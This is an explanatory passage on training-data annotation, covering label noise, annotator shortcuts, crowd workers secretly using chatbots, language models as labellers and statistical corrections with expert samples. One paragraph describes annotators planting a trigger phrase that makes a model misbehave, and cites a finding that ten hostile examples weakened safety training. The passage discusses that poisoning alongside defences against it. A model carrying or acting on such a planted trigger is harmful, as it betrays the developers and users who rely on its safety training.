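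Adding labels also brings diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best achievable quality rose in a nearly straight line when plotted against √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 30,000 raises √log M by 0.38, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by 0.34, although the second step takes ten times as many new labels. The pattern held when random errors changed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The experiment used no human labels, and the researchers leave human preferences to future work.

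The best-known argument for small demonstration datasets is LIMA, a 2023 paper from Meta. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen or written examples. Human judges found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. The researchers concluded that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training, and that demonstrations mainly teach it the form of a good answer.

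Later work supports this only in part. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model called s1 on 1,000 problems selected from a pool of 59,000. Training on the whole pool brought no substantial improvement, and training on a random 1,000 gave worse results, so the selection mattered. But the OpenThoughts project (2025) found that scores in mathematics and programming kept rising as its training set grew to 1.2 million examples. A small set may be enough to bring out abilities that a strong model already has, but not to build them in a weaker one. Models wrote the solutions in both projects, so neither measures how many human errors a large dataset can contain before the trained model gets worse.

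### Shortcuts learned from annotators' writing

When people write the data, their habits can reveal the correct label even if every label is correct. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues showed this in 2018 with two large textual entailment datasets. Crowd workers had read a sentence and written three others: one that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that might or might not be true. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the originals. It was right on 67% of one dataset and 53% of the other, compared with the roughly one third expected from guessing.

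The workers had used shortcuts to write quickly. To contradict a sentence, many added "nobody" or "never". To write one that followed from it, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". When the researchers removed the test items that the simple classifier could solve, three full models lost about 14 or 15 points of accuracy. Models trained on more data from the same workers would have learned the shortcuts more thoroughly, as they would any bias. A developer can check for such shortcuts by training a classifier on the annotators' text without the material needed to answer, and looking for telltale patterns if it beats guessing. Similar habits can also let a model learn to recognize individual writers.

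An annotator can also deliberately introduce a pattern, such as one that makes a model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears. A low error rate is little protection, because a saboteur can place a few wrong examples where they have the most effect and do the rest of the work well. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites research in which as few as ten hostile examples weakened a model's safety training. Hidden gold items won't catch a saboteur who answers them correctly. Developers can make sabotage harder by limiting each person's share of the data, getting independent labels from a second person and recording who wrote what. Those records also let them retrain without a suspect's work.

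### Correcting a sample and training twice

None of these experiments can predict the effect of a particular project's errors, which may be partly random and partly systematic. The developer can measure that effect by correcting a sample of the data and training on both the original and corrected versions.

Zhu and Kang estimated the effect of real human errors in BIRD, a collection of questions about databases, each with a query that should retrieve the answer. One researcher proposed corrections to 600 randomly chosen items, a second checked them, and a third helped settle disagreements. They corrected 372 items, or 62%. Across five base models, training on the original items gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. Both versions had the same number of items, so the difference didn't come from the amount of data.

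To copy this design, the developer has experts relabel a random sample without seeing the existing labels, then trains the same starting model on each set of labels with identical settings. The developer should repeat each training run at least three times with different random seeds, in case one run is as erratic as Llama-2's. A random sample is better than a selection of suspicious items because automatic signals for finding wrong labels are weak. In Cho and colleagues' experiment with 20% of labels flipped at random, only 30.1% were flipped in the fifth of comparisons that their method rated least reliable.

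To help tell whether the errors are random or systematic, the developer can make a third version of the sample by taking the experts' labels and randomly changing as many as the experts corrected. If a model trained on the original labels is about as good as one trained on this version, the original errors are behaving like random errors, and more labels should help. If it is clearly worse, the errors are probably systematic, and the developer has to change the guidelines or the annotators. The developer can also train on a quarter, half and all of the sample, since the accuracy lost to random errors should shrink as the data grows, while the accuracy lost to systematic errors should persist.

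Experts also have to check the test items. Suppose annotators mark all criticism of politicians as harmful, although the guidelines say it is harmless, and these criticisms make up 150 of 1,000 test items. One model learns this mistake from the annotators' labels, and another learns the correct rule from the experts' labels. Both models are right on 90% of the other 850 comments, which the annotators labelled correctly.

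| Who labelled the test items | Model trained on annotators' labels | Model trained on experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| The same annotators | 91.5% | 76.5% |
| Experts | 76.5% | 91.5% |

On the annotators' test, the better model looks 15 points worse, because the test counts the shared mistake as a correct answer. Random errors in the test labels do less harm. With two possible labels, they change the measured accuracy by the same formula as flipped comparisons. If 10% of the experts' test labels were wrong at random, the two models would score 71.2% and 83.2%. The gap would shrink, but the better model would still score higher.

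The test also has to be large enough to detect a modest difference. Suppose that, on 1,000 expert-checked items, the model trained on corrected labels gets 75 right that the other model gets wrong, and gets 45 wrong that the other gets right. Its accuracy is then 3 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 5 points for these two models. With 300 items and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −1 to 7, and the developer couldn't tell whether the corrections had helped.

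## Deciding what to hand over to a language model

Paid annotators sometimes paste a task into a chatbot and submit its answer. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers about this between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they believed a language model had written. This figure may be too high if researchers already worried about the problem were more likely to respond, or too low if some machine-written answers went unnoticed.

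### Chatbot answers that nobody ordered

Crowd workers began using language models for their tasks soon after chatbots became popular. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers on one summarisation task had used a language model. Summaries are easy to hand to a chatbot, so the rate may have been lower for other work.

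The 44 researchers in the newer survey relied on these signs:

| Sign | Share of the 44 |
|---|---|
| A style typical of chatbots | 64% |
| Unusually fast completion | 64% |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 43% |
| Very similar answers from several workers | 32% |
| Leftover formatting marks | 32% |
| The worker's own admission | 20% |
| Detection software | 11% |

Only a worker's admission comes close to proving that they used a chatbot. Formatting marks are fairly clear evidence. Writing style is weaker evidence, because it is a matter of judgement and a worker can ask the chatbot to write less like one. Checking speed at least catches careless work, whether or not the worker used a chatbot.

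Detection software misses some machine-written answers and flags some that people wrote. Suppose a chatbot wrote 300 of 1,000 answers, and the software flags 80% of those and 10% of the human answers. It flags 240 machine answers and 70 human ones, so almost a quarter of the flagged answers come from honest workers, and 60 machine answers stay in the data. Velutharambath and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how the data was filtered and comparing the results with and without the suspicious answers.

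Of the 44 researchers, 31 had expected the problem and taken precautions. Twenty-one had warned workers not to use chatbots, 19 had included attention checks, ten had disabled copying and pasting, and six had added a CAPTCHA. The survey asked about precautions only if a researcher had seen machine-written text, so these figures don't show that the precautions are useless. But a warning can give workers the idea of using a chatbot, a chatbot can pass many attention checks, and a worker can retype or photograph a question that can't be copied. Earlier research cited in the survey found that such measures reduce chatbot use without eliminating it.

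These answers defeat the purpose of paying people, since a developer who wanted a chatbot's answers could have bought them directly for much less. They also tend to resemble one another, so a dataset that seems to come from hundreds of writers may mostly reflect one model's habits. If the developer uses the answers to test a model, the test may partly measure how closely that model resembles the one that wrote them.

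The same applies to labels, because aggregation relies on annotators making independent mistakes. Suppose a third of annotators use the same chatbot and three people label each item. On about 26% of items, at least two of the three will submit the chatbot's answer and decide the majority vote. Dawid–Skene could make this worse by treating these annotators' matching answers as a sign of accuracy.

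### Models compared with crowd workers and trained coders

A developer can also openly hand the work to a model if the model's labels are good enough. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on 14 yes-or-no tasks from political science, such as whether a text concerns taxes. The three doctoral students who wrote the paper labelled 100 texts for each task. Thirteen language models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, followed the same written rules.

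| Tasks | Alpha among the students | Alpha between each model and the students |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The table leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. The others agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another.

The crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did. At least ten of the study's 165 crowd workers did each task, on only 20 of the 100 texts: the ten on which the models had agreed most and the ten on which the models had agreed least. On these texts, the average alpha with the students was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers. The crowd workers had the higher alpha on three of the 14 tasks, one of them by less than 0.01. These figures are for individual workers, so a majority vote might have narrowed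 the gap.

The students were a convenient but imperfect standard. They knew what the study was meant to test, and they had neither practised the tasks nor discussed hard cases. A trained team would probably have agreed more, setting a higher standard for the models. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, had also helped draft the rules.

A model had helped to write the rules used in this comparison, so the researchers repeated it with detailed rules from three other projects. In one, six original coders agreed with one another at an average alpha of 0.45, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each agreed with them at about 0.44. The models' good results therefore don't seem to depend on rules that a model had helped to write.

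The TED talk study by Imamovic and colleagues offers similar evidence. Models came closer to the senior researcher's labels than the linguistics students did. One model reached an F1 of 77 after further training, but that researcher was the only judge of which labels were correct.

A model's accuracy also varies widely within a field. Tseng and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on their five expert-labelled datasets. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 69% accuracy, but scored 86.5% on one legal dataset and 47% on the other. Current models are much stronger, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, but the gap between the two legal datasets is still a reason to test a model on the actual task rather than rely on its reputation in the field.

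### Training classifiers on machine labels

Agreement doesn't directly show how useful labels are for training. Hakimi and colleagues measured this with their TikTok comments. GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions as the crowd workers about all 25,974 comments in the pool, which cost $28. The researchers then used either human or machine labels to train four small pretrained models to recognise hostility to immigrants, and tested them on comments that several people had labelled. The scores below average the F1 for "anti-immigrant" and the F1 for "not":

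| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from crowd workers | 74.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2, two questions | 73.6 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 72.4 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2, two questions | 71.8 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2, one question | 70.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2, one question | 73.9 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 74.2 |

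With the same number of labels, GPT-5.2 and the crowd were about equally useful. When trained on all the machine labels, three of the four classifiers beat their human-trained versions by 2.4 to 4.5 points, while german-bert did 2.2 points worse. Labels from Qwen3.5, a model that developers can run on their own computers, gave results close to those from human labels.

According to the paper's abstract, machine labels have an advantage only with the two-question format, which is true for 3,800 labels but not for the full pool. With 3,800 labels, the one-question format produced worse classifiers than human labels did in every case. With the full pool, one-question labels also beat the human ones on three classifiers and came within 0.1 points on the fourth.

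A larger pool of labels made up for much of the score lost to the poorer question, but it didn't remove the bias toward flagging too many comments. GPT-5.2 marked 30.2% of comments as anti-immigrant when asked one question and 21.8% when asked two. The classifiers trained on the full set of one-question labels wrongly flagged 2.8 to 3.7 comments for every hostile one they missed, compared with 1.9 to 2.7 for those trained on human labels.

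Hakimi and colleagues put the cost of the 3,800 human labels at $316, about 11 times the cost of the machine labels. They divided the study's total cost of $416 by its 5,000 comments. But the 1,200 test comments had between three and six labels each, so the study collected 8,150 labels, at about 5 cents each. At that price, the 3,800 training labels cost about $194, or seven times as much as the machine labels. Machine labelling is still far cheaper, at a tenth of a cent per comment, and it spares people from reading hateful comments.

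Neither figure includes the human labels needed for testing. Without them, the researchers couldn't have known that the machine labels worked, or that german-bert was an exception.

### Errors that models share

Models can also agree with one another and be wrong. In the TikTok study, this was clearest for comments about border control. The crowd marked about a third of them as anti-immigrant, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, each tested in two configurations, marked between 78% and 96%. One comment that GPT-5.2 flagged with the one-question prompt read in full, in translation, "This border was protected before too". The models seem to have reacted to a negative tone combined with words about borders, even when the target was a politician or a policy.

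The crowd workers often disagreed with each other about border comments, so their labels aren't a firm standard. But the independent expert who re-labelled 120 of the test comments also found that Qwen3.5 flagged too many comments as anti-immigrant. The expert and Qwen3.5 disagreed on 29 comments, 26 of which only the model had flagged.

Border comments made up only about 1% of the test set, so removing them changed the classifiers' scores by at most 0.4 points. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have missed the problem, which would matter a great deal to a moderator handling a debate about borders.

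Comparing how often people and models use a label isn't enough either. On 38 comments about Islam, the crowd marked 66% as anti-immigrant and GPT-5.2, with two questions, marked 63%, but they gave the same label to only half the comments. Random labels at those rates would agree about 54% of the time, so their agreement was no better than chance despite the similar totals.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that agreement with human labels can't show that a model measures the right thing when the labels themselves are doubtful. Their example is a popular collection of rated summaries. People rated fluency by comparing five summaries at once on a five-point scale. Later researchers gave models other definitions and scales, but still treated a correlation with the human ratings as evidence that the models worked.

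Nakamura and colleagues also doubt that human labels are always correct, but they draw a different conclusion. They see little reason to prefer people's labels if models and careful people agree equally well and struggle with the same texts. That is reasonable for choosing between two ways of applying the same rules, but it doesn't show that either gives the right answer. Important labels still need an outside check, such as an expert's answer or what later happened.

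### Sending disputed items to people

One way to divide the work is to have several models label everything and send people the items on which they disagree. Nakamura and colleagues measure disagreement with a number called Gini impurity:

2p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of models that answer "yes". The result is the chance that two models, each picked at random from the full list, give different answers. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. If ten of 13 models answer "yes", it is 2 × 10/13 × 3/13, or about 0.36.

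Impurity is a useful guide to difficulty. On the seven tasks with higher agreement, it averaged 0.075 for texts on which the three students agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they disagreed. The specialists who labelled some of the texts for two of the tasks matched the models about 90% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, and 56% of the time where the models agreed least.

The developer should first drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, since its disagreements may only show that it can't apply the labeling rules. The developer can then save a lot of money by having people label only the comments on which the remaining models disagree. Suppose three models label 10,000 comments at a tenth of a cent per label and agree on 8,500. Three people then label each of the other 1,500 at 5 cents per label. The total is $30 + $225, or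 $255, compared with $1,500 for three human labels on every comment.

But routing misses errors that the models share. If they are wrong on 4% of the comments they agree about, 340 errors remain that no person sees. The developer therefore has to check a random sample of those comments too. At that error rate, a sample of 100 has a 98% chance of containing at least one error.

People may not be able to settle the disputed items either, since even specialists agreed on only 60% of them. If a text supports both answers, making annotators pick one hides the uncertainty, so Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If 30% of texts are clearly "yes" and another 10% could go either way, the true share is between 30% and 40%.

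When running several models isn't practical, a single model's confidence can help decide which labels a person should check. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) describes a system for sorting customers' requests into about 250 types. A model checks a proposed label by producing a single token, and the system uses that token's probability to decide whether to accept the label or pass the request to a person. The best versions were at least as accurate as ordinary annotators, measured against expert labels.

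A classifier's confidence is a less reliable guide to its mistakes when it has been trained on machine labels. In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's two-question labels were more than 90% confident in 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Moderators who read only the comments a classifier is unsure about will therefore miss more of its mistakes if it was trained on machine labels.

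### The alternative annotator test

Before replacing people altogether, a developer needs to know whether a model's score is good enough. An F1 of 60 might be poor on an easy task but higher than most people would score on a hard one. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the model with individual annotators. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

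Suppose A, B and C have each labelled the same 100 comments "harmful" or "harmless". The developer checks whether A's labels or the model's agree better with those of B and C. On most comments, A and the model do equally well. One does better only when A and the model give different labels while B and C agree with each other.

Suppose that, out of 100 comments, the model does better than annotator A on 12, A does better on eight, and they tie on 80. The model is then at least as good as A on 92% of comments, and A is at least as good as the model on 88%. The test subtracts an allowance from A's figure because a person costs more. With an allowance of ten points, the model has to beat 78%. A paired t-test gives a probability of about 0.001 that it would do this well if it didn't meet that standard, so it passes. Without the allowance, the probability would be about 0.19, and the model would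 fail.

The developer repeats this with B and then C set aside, and corrects for running three tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, here two of the three.

With the allowance, a slightly worse model can pass. If A had done better on 12 of 100 comments and the model on eight, the model would have failed (p ≈ 0.09), but with 400 comments in the same proportions it would have beaten A (p ≈ 0.004). The developer should therefore set the allowance before seeing the results, based on how much accuracy the saving is worth.

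Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets. Nine of the datasets had at least one combination that passed. This result makes replacing human annotators look easier than it is, because trying many combinations raises the chance that one passes by luck. It is safer to choose the model and prompt on one sample and test them on another.

The test also requires the same people to label all the items, which is rare in crowd work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program repeatedly draws a random sample of items with at least three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and recalculates alpha. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha has to stay above 0.56.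 The model passes if it meets the limit in at least about 95% of the samples.

Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings passed (35%). When each model used its best prompt, 95 passed (47%). The result depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. If alpha is 0.10, disagreement is 0.90 and the test lets it rise by 0.09, so a model could pass even if it reduced alpha from 0.10 to 0.01.

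Both tests measure how well a model's labels match the annotators' labels, not whether the annotators are right, so a model that shares their mistakes has an advantage. Using expert annotators reduces this risk. A model can also pass while matching a minority of annotators poorly, so Omar and colleagues suggest running a separate test for each group whose views matter.

### Correcting machine labels with a small expert sample

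A model that fails these tests can still be useful if the developer needs a total or an average. Prediction-powered inference combines many machine labels with a few expert ones and uses the expert labels to measure the model's bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

estimate = λ × (model's average on unchecked items) + average of (expert's label − λ × model's label) on checked items

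Labels count as 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless". The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the machine labels get. If λ is 0, the formula uses only the average of the expert's labels.

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of 10,000 comments is harmful. An expert labels 200 chosen at random:

| | Expert: harmful | Expert: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Model: harmful | 46 | 20 |
| Model: harmless | 4 | 130 |

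The expert marks 50 of the 200 comments as harmful, or 25%, while the model marks 66, or 33%, so the model overestimates by eight percentage points. It marks 30% of the other 9,800 comments as harmful, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 30% − 8%, or 22%.

The estimate of 22% is lower than the expert's 25% because the sample seems to contain unusually many harmful comments. The model labeled 33% of the sample as harmful but 30% of the other comments, so the formula subtracts the 3-point difference. The 95% interval is ± 4.8 points, compared with ± 6.0 from the expert labels alone.

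Setting λ to about 0.65, the best value in this example, narrows the estimate further, to 23% ± 4.2 points. Without the model, the developer would need about 410 expert labels to get the same precision, so using the machine labels has about the same effect as doubling the number of expert labels.

The gain depends on r, the correlation between the model's labels and the expert's. When unchecked items far outnumber checked ones, the best λ multiplies the variance by about 1 − r². Here r is 0.72, so the variance falls by about half. If r were 0.3, it would fall by only 9%, and 200 expert labels would give about the same precision as 220 without the model's labels. If the model's labels are uninformative, there is no gain, as the sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirm.

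The expert has to label a random sample, or one in which the developer knows each item's chance of selection and adjusts for it. Labeling only the items on which models disagree isn't enough, because the model's error rate on them is unusually high. The method also assumes the expert's labels are correct, so any bias in them carries over to the estimate.

The same correction works for other quantities. For example, a developer can have a model grade thousands of answers and use a few hundred human grades to estimate the true average. The correction also works for regressions, where uncorrected machine errors can bias the results and make them look more certain than they are. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), developers can get more from the same human labels if they keep the model's probabilities instead of only its top choice.

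But prediction-powered inference corrects the estimate, not the individual labels. In the example, the developer knows that about 23% of comments are harmful but not which comments the model mislabeled. A classifier trained on the machine labels would still learn to flag too many comments.

### The work that remains for lay annotators

These results leave lay annotators with much less routine labelling to do. When the rules are clear and a model has passed a test on the task, it is hard to justify paying people to label tens of thousands of training items. People are more useful for supplying the labels that the developer tests the model against, and for doing the tasks it fails. In Omar and colleagues' experiments, more than half of the pairings failed even with the best prompts.

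Developers also still need lay annotators when they want to measure the annotators' own reactions. A model can predict which of two explanations a typical reader will find clearer, but only real readers can show whether the prediction is right. Real people also need to check predictions about preferences that differ between groups, because a model that matches the majority's preferences can miss everyone else's.

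A few of the researchers in the survey expected people to move from producing answers to verifying them. Verification suits factual work, as long as some annotators label the items without seeing the model's answer.

Undisclosed chatbot use does the most harm in the work still left to people, because a chatbot's opinion can't replace a human reader's. But a complete ban isn't always necessary. About half of the 120 researchers who gave a view thought chatbots were acceptable for some purposes, such as correcting the grammar of an answer that expresses the worker's own opinion. Fourteen thought they were never acceptable in crowd work. If a project allows some use, its instructions should give examples of what is and isn't allowed, and workers should be able to report what they used without losing pay.

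When the answers have to be entirely human, supervised sessions are safer than an open marketplace. One researcher in the survey preferred a small in-house group and regular random checks of its answers. Such a group is easier to supervise, but it can't represent as wide a range of readers as a large crowd.
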